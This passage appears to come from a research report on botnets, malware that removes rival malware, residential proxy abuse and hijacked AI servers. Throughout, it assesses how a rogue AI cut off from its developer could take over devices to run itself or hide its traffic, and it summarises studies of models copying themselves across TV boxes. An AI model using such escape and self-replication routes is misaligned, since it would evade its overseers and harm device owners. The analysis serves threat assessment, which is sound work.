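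Even this network was partly rented. Besides hacked devices, it included cloud servers and a commercial proxy service that people in China buy to get around internet censorship. Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the telecoms company Lumen, had tracked the network for a year and put most emphasis on the commercial service. Nanjing Xinjiuwei bought premium subscriptions, so it didn't have to hack and manage thousands more devices, and its customers' traffic mixed with that of ordinary people streaming video. The US agencies also found that Nanjing Xinjiuwei's staff bought and sold access to victims' networks in freelance hacking markets.

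Price and secrecy are weak reasons for a state to build its own botnet when criminals already control so many devices, because shared networks of hacked devices offer both. The UK Defence Journal summarises an April 2026 warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its foreign partners about Chinese networks of hacked devices, which the centre called low-cost and deniable. Several groups share the same devices, which makes it hard to tell who is behind an attack.

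Control is a more likely reason. Nanjing Xinjiuwei had almost ten years of scanning results, so when someone discovered a new vulnerability, the company could quickly look up which devices had it and add them to the network. It could let customers choose which devices their traffic passed through, and no criminal could sell the same devices to someone else or cut off access without warning. The company served several government customers every day and needed lasting access, while Turla could accept the risks of relying on criminals because it needed someone else's infection only long enough to install its own backdoor.

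These networks can last for years. *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* (Uren, 2026) compares QTRouter with two earlier botnets. The KV botnet ran for nearly two years before the US disrupted it in December 2023, and Raptor Train ran for more than four years before it was disrupted in September 2024.

A shared network is also a bigger target. QTRouter and QScan both relied on domain names hard-coded into their software, so the FBI could disable them for every customer at once by seizing those names. But such losses may not last. Uren notes that since the KV botnet was disrupted, a sister network has more than doubled in size.

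### Did anyone want the computing power?

In the published accounts, none of these actors took over devices for their computing power. The GRU wanted addresses to hide behind, Turla wanted information from particular people, the NSA wanted places from which to observe networks, and QTRouter's customers wanted routes to their targets. Only the criminals behind Amadey used their victims' processors heavily, to mine cryptocurrency, and Turla is not reported to have done the same.

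QScan is the most telling example because it did need computers to work through large numbers of tasks, more than two million on one day in 2024. Nanjing Xinjiuwei had thousands of hacked devices available, but the US agencies found that it ran QScan mainly on rented servers outside China. It may have chosen them for reliability, and perhaps also because they let it change addresses to avoid detection, which Black Lotus Labs saw it do about once a month.

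A rogue AI might have different priorities from these states. Intelligence agencies have their own data centres and can buy more hardware, so they have little reason to use other people's home computers for processing power. But an AI cut off from its developer's computers might have nowhere else to run.

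## Malware that removes its rivals

A rogue AI would find other people's malware already running on many of the machines it could break into. It could leave that malware alone, or remove it and keep the machine for itself (displacement). Criminals have long used displacement, and much of the malware that infects home routers and cameras now does it automatically.

Criminals have no technical need to remove rival malware. Hilt, Mercês and colleagues point out in *Worm War*, a 2020 report for the security company Trend Micro, that one router could carry several infections at once. But botnet owners don't want to share its bandwidth. A router flooding one website has less capacity for another customer's attack, and two cryptocurrency miners on one processor each earn less. Security products also often block a device's address once they have seen it taking part in a botnet, so one criminal's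 carelessness could ruin a connection that another was selling as a residential proxy.

### From email worms to home routers

The first well-known contest began in early 2004 between three families of Windows worm, Netsky, Bagle and MyDoom. Kramarenko (2004), in *Internet*, reports that researchers at the security company Sophos found that versions of Bagle and Netsky removed signs of each other's infections. MyDoom's creators then released a version that Netsky could not disable. The Register (2004) counted nine new versions of Bagle and three of Netsky in less than a week.

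The worm writers also hid insults to one another in their code. Silicon Republic's *It’s war as worm writers trade secret insults in code* (2004) reprinted a message in Bagle that told Netsky's author "don't ruin our business". That business was probably spam. A Sophos analyst told the NZ Herald that spammers were thought to be behind MyDoom and Bagle, because many versions left a way back into the PC that could be used to send spam. The analyst saw no profit motive in Netsky and suggested that its author might be jealous of the attention the others got. The Register raised the possibility that the whole feud was a smokescreen.

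None of the three worms needed a rival to have infected a machine first. *Beagle Lessons* describes them all as mass mailers, and each reached new victims by sending out large numbers of emails itself.

The fight moved to household internet of things (IoT) devices in 2016 with Mirai, which got into internet-connected cameras, video recorders and routers by trying common factory passwords. Mirai's original code included a routine for shutting down an older rival called Anime. Its source code became public that autumn, and copycats were soon competing for the same devices. Dale Drew, then chief security officer of the telecoms company Level 3, described "a turf war to get the most control over IoT devices" in IBTimes UK's *Mirai botnet hackers unleash cyber turf war, enslave Chinese firm's surveillance cameras*.

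By 2020 the ability to remove rivals was a standard feature. Hilt and colleagues found it in versions of Mirai, Kaiten and Qbot, the three free code bases that most router botnets grew out of. The Momentum botnet carried a list of 438 names of processes to shut down. Criminals without the skill to build such malware could buy packages that included a private botnet variant, a tool for removing rivals, a password guesser and help with the setup, some for a little over $150. Trend Micro's home security software recorded 249 million attempts to guess router passwords in December 2019, up from 23 million in September. Hilt and colleagues thought infected routers were the most likely source of the increase.

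### How often devices change hands

All this effort suggests that vulnerable devices are scarce. The best measurement comes from *Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Griffioen, 2022), a doctoral thesis that followed 39 variants of Mirai across roughly 200,000 infected devices, using data from around 2018. Griffioen set up decoy devices and waited for infected ones to attack them. Because of a weakness in how Mirai generated random numbers, Griffioen could work out from a single packet when the sender's infection had begun. This showed when a device had restarted and which variant infected it next.

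About 27,000 devices became infected on an average day, and almost as many were cleaned. Of the new infections, 88.5 per cent were on devices that someone had exploited before, usually with the same variant. Mirai doesn't survive a restart, so a router that loses power comes back on clean but just as vulnerable as before. About 28,000 devices, or one in seven, passed from one variant to another at least once during the study, while some 175,000 carried only one.

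A device's previous holder has a head start in reinfecting it. Mirai sends every working password to its operator's server, so the operator can log back in without guessing. Reinfections by the same variant took an hour and a half on average, compared with 33 hours for reinfections in general. Griffioen suspected that some operators were watching for devices that dropped out, but couldn't prove it from outside. Big botnets also found freed devices faster than small botnets did, because they had more machines searching. Griffioen concluded that new botnets had a hard time establishing themselves.

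The newcomers that did well had often found a way in that nobody else was using. The operators of one variant, Masuta, had 810 devices until they added the factory password of an old video recorder to their list and gained 2,645 more in Vietnam in a single day. So devices may be scarce only for people who all try the same passwords. Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs*, written nearly ten years after Mirai's release, describes factory passwords as a weakness that criminals still exploit widely.

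A later study found little competition between Hajime and Mozi, two large descendants of Mirai. In *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet*, Böck, Sundermann and colleagues (2023) tracked both botnets for eight months from July 2022. They found 16,221 internet addresses where both had appeared within a day of each other, in most cases likely because two infected devices shared an address. Only 611 addresses fitted the pattern of one botnet displacing the other, and that count is probably too high because internet providers reassign addresses. Hajime had ten methods of infecting devices and Mozi had fifteen, but they shared only four. Böck and colleagues speculated that operators deliberately choose different methods to avoid competing.

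However, nobody was really running either botnet. Hajime had received no updates since 2018, and Mozi's operators had been arrested in 2021. The study is good evidence that two botnets can survive on different devices, but it can't show how two active operators would behave if they wanted the same ones.

Malware can also guard a device well without an operator controlling it. Hajime and Mozi both close the openings they came in through. When Böck and colleagues looked up a sample of infected addresses in Shodan, a search engine for connected devices, they found results for about half of Hajime's but only 14 per cent of Mozi's. They attributed the difference to Mozi's ability to survive a restart, which leaves the device open for almost no time before the malware closes it again.

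### PCPJack

Two cases from 2026 show malware displacing its rivals, one on cloud servers and one on routers. The first involves TeamPCP, a criminal group that became notorious early in the year for tampering with software that other developers rely on. *TeamPCP Traced Back to 2020 Cryptojacking Operation* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Oligo has since linked the group to break-ins going back to 2020 and to a botnet of hijacked AI servers.

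On 28 April, researchers at SentinelLABS, part of the security company SentinelOne, found a program that began by deleting TeamPCP's tools from any server it reached. SentinelLABS's *PCPJack* describes the program and how they first considered whether another researcher had written it to clean up after the group, since people have released malware meant to clean devices before. They ruled that out because the program's later stages stole passwords and keys, spread to other servers, and reported to its operator whether it had replaced TeamPCP on each one.

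PCPJack's reason for removing rival malware isn't obvious. It doesn't mine cryptocurrency, which SentinelLABS found very unusual for a campaign of its kind. Instead, it collects logins for cloud accounts, databases, bulk email services and cryptocurrency exchanges, and a second set of tools on the same server also looked for keys to OpenAI's and Anthropic's paid services. Copying passwords uses almost no computing power, so the usual explanation, that malware removes rivals to avoid sharing the processor, fits badly here.

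SentinelLABS suspected that a former member of TeamPCP was behind PCPJack, partly because it targets many of the same services as the group's early campaigns, but had no firm evidence. A grudge would explain why PCPJack targets one rival in particular. There could also be practical reasons. A miner slows a server down and may lead its owner to investigate and change all the passwords, which would make the logins PCPJack stole worthless. Two thieves selling the same logins would also presumably each get less for them.

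Deleting TeamPCP's tools doesn't retrieve what the group has already taken, though. If TeamPCP copied a company's cloud login in March, it can still use or sell that login after PCPJack has removed the group from the server. Displacing a rival can therefore give an intruder exclusive use of a server's processors, but not necessarily of the credentials found there.

How PCPJack gets into servers matters most for the larger question. It takes website names from a public archive of the web, looks for cloud services that their owners have left exposed, and exploits known flaws. It doesn't get in through TeamPCP's malware or work from a list of TeamPCP's victims, so it would infect a server in the same way if TeamPCP had never been there. The two overlap because they look for the same kinds of badly protected server.

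### C0XMO

The router case is C0XMO, which Fortinet's research team, FortiGuard Labs, discovered in March 2026. It is a new variant of Qbot, also known as Gafgyt, which is one of the three code bases in *Worm War*. *IoT Botnet C0XMO Adds Competitor-Killing Capability* (Paganini, 2026) reports that it gets into routers mainly through a flaw that has been public since 2021 but that many owners have never fixed. Its operators use the routers to flood websites, gaming services and voice platforms with traffic, so in this case bandwidth is a good reason to remove rival malware.

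C0XMO first makes sure that it will restart if anything stops it, then attacks rival malware more thoroughly than the original Mirai did. It stops rival programs, deletes their files and tries to remove the settings that would restart them. It also shuts down security testing tools, some network services and some programming utilities. Paganini doesn't say how many devices C0XMO has infected or how many rivals it has removed, so the account doesn't show how well the malware works in practice.

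Like PCPJack, C0XMO has to break in before it can remove anything. It also has several other ways of spreading, including password guessing, and none of them depends on a rival's infection.

### What a rival's infection is worth

Displacing Torpig would have meant breaking into every PC in the botnet, which the Santa Barbara group avoided by taking it over. Automation reduces that work, because once a worm has a working way in, infecting ten thousand devices takes its operator little more effort than infecting ten. The more important difference is which devices each method reaches. A takeover reaches every device the malware still controls, including those the original operator has locked against everyone else, while displacement reaches only the devices the newcomer could have infected anyway, except those where the lock keeps it out.

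In 2025 the security company Red Canary found an intruder who had broken into cloud servers through a flaw in business software and then installed the fix for it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attacker “Patches” Vulnerability Post Exploitation to Lock Out Competition* reports that this was probably meant to keep other criminals out. The intruder didn't lose access, because by then there were other ways back in, as Red Canary explained in IT Brew's *why cyberattackers want to patch things up* (2025). A newcomer looking for servers with that flaw would pass over these servers, even though a criminal already controlled them.

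Displacement does have one advantage in that it can leave the previous operator with nothing on the device, not even a fallback like Mebroot. This may not last, because an evicted operator who still has the router's password can log in again after the next restart, unless the newcomer has changed the password or blocked access.

Existing infections do help a newcomer a little. Many infected devices give themselves away by attacking others, which let Griffioen find 200,000 of them with decoys. Griffioen also saw operators of smaller botnets copy passwords that larger ones had introduced. Malware sometimes fails to shut out its rivals. The original Mirai looked for two ways into a device but closed only one, and 8.9 per cent of the infected devices in the study carried more than one variant at once. When a large botnet collapses, whoever reaches its devices first can take them, as the operators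 of Aisuru did after a rival called Rapper Bot fell in 2025.

A rogue AI could use all of this as leads, which would save some searching and perhaps some guesswork about passwords, but it would still have to break into the devices itself. An AI that was good at finding new flaws would need the leads even less, because it could attack devices that nobody else knew how to break into, as Masuta's operators did. The claim that millions of existing infections make a rogue AI's task easier is therefore weak for displacing rival malware, but much stronger for taking over a botnet, which depends on a mistake by its operator.

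An AI that did use other people's routers, even just to relay its traffic, would also have to keep control of them. Griffioen found that routers stayed infected for only about 12 hours on average before they restarted, and after each restart the AI would have to reinfect the router before anyone else who had the password. Its software would be new, so it wouldn't be on a list like Momentum's, but that might not protect it from malware like C0XMO. C0XMO also shuts down ordinary programming tools, so it could stop the AI's software without C0XMO's operators knowing what it was.

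## Kimwolf's access to Badbox 2.0

C0XMO and PCPJack have to break into each device before they can remove a rival's malware. The operators of Kimwolf, a botnet of more than two million devices, may have found a shortcut. Krebs on Security (2026), the website of the investigative journalist Brian Krebs, reported in January that they apparently had an account on the control panel of Badbox 2.0, a botnet of more than ten million devices. Both botnets consist mainly of cheap TV boxes running versions of Android that Google hasn't certified. The report is the clearest recent account of one criminal group getting inside another's botnet.

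Many Badbox 2.0 devices came with the malware installed, and others got it from apps that owners had to install during set-up. The operators used the devices largely for advertising fraud. Google's *We’re taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) announced a lawsuit against the operators and called Badbox 2.0 the largest known botnet of internet-connected TVs. Google couldn't name any of the 25 defendants.

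### One screenshot from one source

Krebs's main evidence was a screenshot of the Badbox 2.0 control panel. It came from a close former associate of Kimwolf's two administrators, who used the nicknames Dort and Snow. The associate said the administrators had taken the screenshot themselves while logged in. The panel listed seven authorised users, and the one logged in was called "ABCD". According to the associate, this account belonged to Dort, who had somehow added an email address to the list.

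Krebs doubted the story until he looked into the other six users, who all had addresses at qq.com, a Chinese email service. He traced two of the addresses using company listings, domain registrations and leaked passwords. They led to two people who had worked at the same Chinese app developer, and to several websites that the security company HUMAN had already linked to Badbox 2.0. The other four addresses belonged to people in China with no apparent connection to those companies.

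These checks make it likely that the panel was genuine, because a forger would have had to know which obscure addresses belonged on it. A careful forger could perhaps have worked that out from HUMAN's published list and old registration records, with a lot of effort. The checks are much weaker evidence about ABCD, because only the source's word connects that account to Dort, and a former associate may have had private reasons to embarrass the pair.

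A screenshot also can't show what the account could do. The source said Dort could use the account to load Kimwolf's malware directly onto Badbox 2.0 devices, but Krebs didn't report any devices infected this way. Kimwolf could therefore have gained at most ten million devices, and there is no public evidence that it gained any.

The source didn't know how Dort had got in. A stolen password, a flaw in the panel or help from an insider would all fit the screenshot. The method matters to anyone hoping to do the same, including an AI, because a skilled newcomer might find a flaw alone but would need the right contacts to get an insider's help.

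Any access Dort had probably didn't last long. Krebs sent the screenshot to all the qq.com addresses and asked about the odd account, which gave Badbox 2.0's administrators a chance to delete it. Deleting the account may have been enough to shut Dort out, whereas Torpig's operators needed a second piece of malware to get their machines back from the Santa Barbara researchers.

### How Kimwolf grew through rented connections

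The source's explanation of why Dort wanted the account fits how Kimwolf had grown. Its operators had been infecting devices through residential proxy networks, and the companies running those networks were closing the gap that allowed this.

A residential proxy is supposed to send a customer's traffic through a device in someone's home and only out to the internet. Many proxy companies failed to stop customers from reaching other devices in the same home, or the relaying device itself. TV boxes and digital photo frames often accept commands from anyone on the home network, because their makers expect the router to keep strangers out. Kimwolf's operators used rented proxy connections to get past the router and install their malware.

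Krebs on Security reported on 2 January 2026 that Benjamin Brundage, founder of the security company Synthient, had found in late 2025 that new Kimwolf infections matched addresses for rent from IPIDEA, a Chinese company with the world's largest residential proxy network. IPIDEA had advertised more than 100 million household connections in a single week. In early December, Brundage said, Kimwolf had almost doubled in size in a week by exploiting IPIDEA's network alone.

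Many TV boxes came from the factory with proxy software installed, so they joined a proxy company's pool as soon as their owners plugged them in. Synthient's *A Broken System Fueling Botnets* reports that Kimwolf would find and infect such a box within minutes. Synthient found that 67 per cent of the exposed Android devices it examined in IPIDEA's pool accepted commands without a password.

Synthient saw about 12 million IP addresses a week but believed that Kimwolf had infected well over 2 million devices. That is fewer than six addresses per device, somewhat below the ratio that the Santa Barbara group measured for Torpig. XLab, a Chinese security company, recorded 2.7 million addresses but estimated that Kimwolf had infected at least 1.8 million devices.

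The operators then installed their own proxy software on the devices and sold the connections. Synthient found that several larger proxy companies were mixing Kimwolf's connections into their pools. A criminal renting from one proxy company could therefore take over a family's TV box in that company's pool and resell its connection under another name.

Kimwolf's growth was partly a rental and partly a takeover. Customers who rent a residential proxy can normally use a device's internet connection but not control the device. Kimwolf's operators used this limited access to take full control of millions of devices, because the sellers hadn't blocked customers from reaching the home network. A newcomer who knew about this gap could have done the same without getting past any other criminal's defences.

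Researchers at the University of Sherbrooke in Canada had already warned in 2022 that customers of an older proxy service, 911S5, could reach shared files and internal websites on the networks behind infected computers. On 17 December 2025, Synthient sent warnings to 11 proxy companies. IPIDEA blamed an old testing module and fixed the problem on 28 December.

According to Krebs's source, these repairs made the Badbox 2.0 account valuable. Badbox 2.0 didn't sell proxy connections itself, so the proxy companies' repairs wouldn't have affected it. Anyone with a working account on its panel could still have reached its devices.

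### What access cost

Kimwolf's operators also sold access to its connections at low prices. In January 2026 Krebs on Security reported that Maskify, a proxy service heavily involved in selling these connections, charged 30 cents per gigabyte and advertised more than six million household addresses. Synthient considered this far cheaper than any other provider. Synthient lists Kimwolf's own early offers at "0.20 cents per GB", or $1,400 a month for unlimited use. The first figure probably should be 20 cents, since a fifth of a cent would have been 1/150 of Maskify's price. At 20 cents, the monthly deal would have been cheaper for anyone relaying more than 7,000 gigabytes a month.

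The U.S. Justice Department reported in *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* that the operators of Kimwolf, Aisuru and two other botnets also sold access to the infected devices to other criminals, who used them to flood websites with traffic. Synthient saw Kimwolf install another company's proxy software, and inferred that the operators earned a fee for each installation. So a customer could pay to have software put on the devices, though the published accounts give no price.

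Some of the attacks seem to have been marketing. Zach Edwards of the security company Infoblox said in CyberScoop's *Justice Department disrupts botnet networks that hijacked 3 million devices* that a flood attack is often "just advertising for the size of an operator's botnet". The operators then earn money by renting out the devices for advertising fraud, attacks on people's accounts and proxy services. Krebs on Security reported that the operators of Aisuru, an older botnet closely related to Kimwolf, began renting hundreds of thousands of devices to proxy services in October 2025, partly to meet demand from companies collecting web pages for AI projects.

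One reason to hijack devices instead of renting them, even when access is this cheap, is the volume of traffic an attack can require. One Aisuru attack in 2025 reached 29.7 terabits per second and lasted 69 seconds. At the peak rate throughout, that would come to about 256,000 gigabytes, which would cost roughly $77,000 at Maskify's price. Somebody who attacks websites several times a day can't afford that, but somebody who wants to browse the web from household addresses could buy 100 gigabytes for $30.

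The more basic reason is that the hijackers were in business to supply these customers. They had to keep adding devices as owners unplugged old ones and defenders blocked their servers. Early on, key figures in Kimwolf offered proxy companies bandwidth for cash up front, and Synthient thought they spent some of the money on servers and outside developers. An AI that entered the same business would compete with sellers who already charged very little.

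Renting a proxy connection can also give a customer a starting point inside a company's network. Riley Kilmer, whose company Spur tracks proxy services, told Krebs on Security that a customer who knows which connections are inside a company can choose one and try to move on to the company's other systems. Infoblox found that almost a quarter of its customers had at least one device in a proxy service that Kimwolf had targeted. Renting such a connection is a cheap way to look for the saved passwords and cloud logins that a TV box doesn't hold, although the renter still has to break into other systems on the network to get them.

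Intelligence services and criminals already rent proxy connections on a large scale. Google (2026) counted 316 groups of attackers, including spies, that used suspected connections from one proxy company, NetNut, in a single week of June 2026. For a rogue AI that only needed to hide where its traffic came from, renting would be cheap and much easier than hijacking a botnet. It would have a stronger reason to hijack one if it couldn't make payments, or if it needed lasting control of devices and a seller might cut off its access.

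### Rapper Bot's devices

When police shut down a botnet, competitors often take over its devices. In August 2025 US prosecutors charged a 22-year-old Oregon man with running Rapper Bot, a large botnet that he and a partner had allegedly rented to extortionists. Investigators seized its servers. According to v01dnl (2025), a blog that summarised Krebs's reporting, Aisuru quickly absorbed the freed devices. The blog also quotes the security expert Roland Dobbins, who said that "Rapper Bot's assets were pieced out by remaining botnets", which suggests that other botnets took some of them too.

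FastNetMon's *End may be near for Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets* (2026) also describes Aisuru expanding to fill the gap left by Rapper Bot, with attacks above 11 terabits per second by September. Neither account gives the number of devices that moved from Rapper Bot to Aisuru. Aisuru was infecting other devices at the same time, so we can't tell from its growth how much Rapper Bot's fall contributed.

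Aisuru's operators didn't need Rapper Bot's servers or passwords to infect the devices it had controlled. The seizure stopped Rapper Bot's operators from giving orders, but the devices were as easy to infect as before. Griffioen found that large botnets reach freed devices faster than small ones, and Aisuru was already large. A newcomer trying to infect the same devices would have been at a large disadvantage.

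Aisuru may also have changed hands. A Brazilian man known as Forky, who admitted helping to market the botnet when it began in late 2024, told Krebs that rivals had since taken it over, and named Dort and Snow as the people now in control. The claim was convenient for him because he was denying any part in Aisuru's record attacks, and he didn't explain how the rivals had taken it over.

There is better evidence that the same people ran both Aisuru and Kimwolf by the end of 2025. On 8 December XLab saw a single server distributing both botnets' malware, which it regarded as definitive evidence. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also treats them as separate code with the same operators. Aisuru's malware ran mainly on routers and cameras, and Kimwolf's on Android devices. Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet* (2025) reports that Aisuru had also infected rented virtual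 machines in public clouds, which would be far more useful for computing than a router.

According to Krebs on Security, the operators used Aisuru, an older botnet they already controlled, to seed Kimwolf in October 2025. A newcomer who took over a botnet might hope to build on its devices in the same way. But most of Kimwolf's growth came later, from the proxy networks.

### Kimwolf after its servers went down

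Defenders first targeted Kimwolf's control servers, and Lumen's Black Lotus Labs began blocking traffic to them in October 2025. Security Affairs' *Lumen disrupts AISURU and Kimwolf botnet by blocking over 550 C2 servers* reports that the operators restored the botnet within hours and that Lumen kept blocking new servers as they appeared. Lumen blocked more than 550 Aisuru and Kimwolf servers over four months.

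In December, takedowns twice disrupted the domain names that infected devices used to find Kimwolf's servers. The operators responded by publishing the current server's address in a public blockchain record, where no registrar could suspend it. In February 2026, Unit 42 found a new version of the malware that added an anonymity network as another backup route. Krebs on Security reported the same month that the operators had then tried a different anonymity network, I2P, and connected so many devices to it that they disrupted it for other users.

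Kimwolf survived partly because it had better hiding places, but also because its operators could easily reinfect devices they had lost contact with. Brundage saw it go from almost nothing to two million infected devices within a couple of days of one takedown by going back through IPIDEA's network. While reinfection was this easy, an outsider would have gained less from taking over Kimwolf's control server than from knowing how Kimwolf found its devices.

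Synthient's disclosure therefore damaged Kimwolf in a way that blocking servers had not. It prompted dozens of proxy companies to repair their networks, and Google took legal action against IPIDEA's servers and domains in the same month. SC Media reported that more than 550 groups of attackers had been using IPIDEA's connections in January. Kimwolf's growth slowed, but other criminals learned about the gap from the disclosure, and several new botnets used the same method to compete for the same devices.

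Within hours of Krebs's first story, someone flooded Synthient's website with traffic, and the operators used their blockchain records to publish Brundage's personal details. Dort later claimed responsibility for at least two hoax emergency calls meant to send armed police to Brundage's home. Researchers who cut off a botnet run by people risk this kind of retaliation, which the Santa Barbara group had worried about in 2009.

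### The March 2026 seizure and afterwards

On 19 March 2026 the United States seized domains and virtual servers belonging to the botnets Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad, while police in Canada and Germany targeted the people suspected of running them. Together, the four botnets had infected more than three million devices.

| Botnet | Attack commands alleged by US prosecutors |
|---|---|
| Aisuru | More than 200,000 |
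| JackSkid | More than 90,000 |
| Kimwolf | More than 25,000 |
| Mossad | More than 1,000 |

Kimwolf's total is low for a botnet that an Amazon executive called the largest of its kind ever detected. Aisuru's total is higher partly because it had been running for about a year longer. The figures also fit Edwards's point that the operators made most of their money from renting.

Canadian police searched an address in Ottawa on the day of the seizure, and in May they arrested a 23-year-old man who lived there. US prosecutors accuse him of being Dort and of operating Kimwolf. According to Krebs on Security, investigators linked him to the botnet through internet addresses, account details, payment records and messages. He had done little to separate his criminal identity from his real one. An AI wouldn't have a home address to search, but it would still leave traces in the accounts and payments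 it used.

The Justice Department's announcement of the seizure doesn't mention Badbox 2.0 or any clean-up of the devices. The FBI had earlier deleted PlugX from infected computers, but this operation targeted the operators' servers, so most of the TV boxes presumably stayed as vulnerable as before. In June the Russian technology site CNews (2026) reported that the loss of Aisuru and Kimwolf had not eased the problem of flood attacks in Russia. Its source was StormWall, which sells protection against such attacks and has an interest in the threat continuing.

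The proxy market also adapted quickly. After Google's action against IPIDEA, many customers moved to NetNut, which was run by a publicly traded Israeli company. In July the FBI seized hundreds of domains connected to NetNut and Popa, a botnet of at least two million devices that supplied NetNut's connections. Brundage told Krebs on Security that the seizure should also weaken the flood botnets, because resellers of the big networks had been much slower than the networks to close the gap Kimwolf used.

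Google had meanwhile found NetNut components made for Badbox 2.0, so Dort's group wasn't the only outsider interested in those devices. Google also noticed that a proxy company that loses its own devices tends to buy capacity from a competitor and resell it. Customers may therefore lose only a few days of service after a takedown before they can rent again, sometimes from the same brand.

By November 2026 Kimwolf had split into much smaller pieces, which network operators found far easier to deal with. Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) attributes much of this to the proxy companies' repairs. The article doesn't say who controls the pieces. Flood attacks remained common, though attackers had shifted towards shorter and more frequent ones. Cloudflare (2026) stopped more than 8,200 an hour between July and September.

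The same Krebs story describes a botnet called XCPE, in which access to TV boxes was for sale before the boxes left the factory. Google concluded that a Chinese manufacturer, Videostrong, had put a backdoor in more than 1.3 million boxes, then charged criminals to load their own software through it. Those customers didn't need to hijack anything. On 2 November Google announced that it had taken legal action to shut down the domains and servers behind XCPE. It expected this to cut off at least ten million more devices, because the same customers had also been spreading their software by other routes.

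## Hijacked servers that can run AI models

The criminals who used Kimwolf and XCPE wanted the TV boxes' internet connections. For an AI looking for somewhere to run, enough memory to hold its weights would matter more. Comparing a model's file size with a device's memory gives a quick first idea of which hijacked machines could run it.

### Model files and device memory

The March 2026 report that ranked sources of computing power also lists the file sizes of several open-weight models. The smallest, with 7 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), take up just under 4 GB compressed. The largest, the programming model Qwen3-Coder, has 480 billion parameters and takes up about 964 GB uncompressed. Compression here means storing each parameter less precisely, usually in 4 bits instead of 16. This shrinks the file to between a quarter and a third of its original size but somewhat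 reduces the model's quality.

The table sets three of those files beside the memory of common machines. The router and PC figures are typical specifications, and models vary.

| Machine | Memory | Small model, compressed (about 4 GB) | Medium model, compressed (about 20 GB) | Large model, uncompressed (about 964 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home router | Up to about 1 GB | No | No | No |
| Cheap TV box | Up to about 4 GB | No | No | No |
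| Office PC | 8 to 16 GB | Yes, but slowly | No | No |
| Gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 5090 | 32 GB on the graphics card | Yes | Yes | No |
| Server with eight Nvidia H100s | 640 GB on the chips | Yes | Yes | No |

The TV box doesn't quite have room for even the small model, because Android uses part of the 4 GB. The H100 server can't hold the largest file, but a compressed version of Qwen3-Coder would take up roughly 240 GB and fit easily.

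The most capable models may get bigger still. The March report estimates that the first model able to run a whole hacking campaign unsupervised would have 1 to 10 trillion parameters, which would come to between 500 GB and 5 TB even after compression, and would need tens to hundreds of H100s. The report also notes that a single gaming card can usually run models as good as the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. An infected gaming PC could therefore become much more useful to an AI within a year with no change to its hardware, though a router with half a gigabyte of memory would gain far less.

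Hacked routers are useful for tasks other than running AI models. MITRE ATT&CK's *Quad7 Activity* describes the Quad7 (or 7777) botnet, a network of hacked home and small-office routers that several China-affiliated groups have used to guess passwords.

### Fifteen TV boxes running one model

In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman, two researchers at the AI company Anthropic, published the best evidence so far on what cheap devices can do. Their paper, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026), concluded that small models might be only months away from being able to copy themselves across household devices such as smart ovens and TV boxes. According to 爱范儿's *AI学会“寄生繁殖”了，Anthropic用15台破电视盒子养活大模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, the researchers bought fifteen off-brand Android boxes for about $55 each, with 4 GB of memory apiece. Linked together,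 the boxes ran a compressed model with 26 billion parameters, which none of them could have held alone, at 0.39 tokens a second.

Small devices can pool their memory. The fifteen boxes had 60 GB between them, nearly as much as two RTX 5090s, for about $825. Their speed doesn't add up in the same way. Another Chinese article, 差评's *要什么英伟达，你家的电视盒子也能跑大模型* (2026), explains that each box held one part of the model and could start only when the box before it had finished, so the boxes spent much of their time waiting. More boxes would make room for a bigger model, but each token would then have to pass through more of them.

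At 0.39 tokens a second, an answer of 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 English words) takes about 43 minutes. An AI agent often needs to produce far more than that, because it plans, tries something, reads the result and tries again. A task that required 100,000 tokens would take the fifteen boxes about three days.

The researchers' boxes were presumably also on throughout, whereas the owners of hijacked boxes unplug them. If each box were on nine-tenths of the time, independently of the others, all fifteen would be on together only about a fifth of the time. The uncompressed Qwen3-Coder would need at least 241 such boxes, which would practically never all be on at once. A botnet of two million TV boxes might in principle run a great many slow copies of a small model, but it could not run a large model at a usable speed.

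Zhou and Freeman also tested whether a model could set itself up on unfamiliar hardware. A 9-billion-parameter model got another model running on eight of nine types of machine, which ranged from a small hobbyist board to Macs and gaming PCs. In a harder test, a larger model, GLM-5.2, had to spread through a closed network of eight simulated Android devices. It reached all eight in four of five runs, and 差评 puts the total at 39 successes and one failure.

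GLM-5.2 was too big to run on those devices itself, though, and instead installed Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model from 2024. Models small enough for a group of TV boxes, with up to about 30 billion parameters, could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when carrying out the whole sequence. Zhou and Freeman expected such models to catch up with GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. Their forecast extends a trend in a general index of AI ability and predicts success only in simplified tests, so it is weak evidence of how a small model would fare against real owners and defenders.

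Even if the forecast is right, an AI that needs three days for a modest task could perhaps survive on TV boxes but do little else. Zhou and Freeman thought an AI like this would be hard to shut down because it would have no central server, but that its numbers might take days to double. Other researchers, who tested an AI-driven worm in 2026, ran its models on captured machines with graphics processors and used weaker devices mainly to extend its reach. Machines with graphics processors are much scarcer than TV boxes, but criminals have been hijacking them since at least 2023.

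### ShadowRay 2.0

*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), a report for the security company Oligo, describes the clearest case. The campaign's victims used Ray, a free program that spreads AI work across a group of linked computers, called a cluster. Ray's developers meant it for closed networks, so anyone who can reach a cluster can run any program on it. Many owners connected their clusters to the open internet anyway, which gave strangers that access. The developers regard this as a matter of correct set-up and have never issued a direct fix.

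Oligo first saw criminals taking advantage of this in late 2023. In early November 2025 it found a different group doing the same on a larger scale, which may have been active since September 2024. The group mostly mined cryptocurrency, and it especially looked for clusters with Nvidia A100s, an older data-centre chip that rents for $3 to $4 an hour. It also collected passwords and cloud logins, and used some of the machines to attack websites. On one server, the intruders could reach a 240 GB archive of a company's source code, AI models and data.

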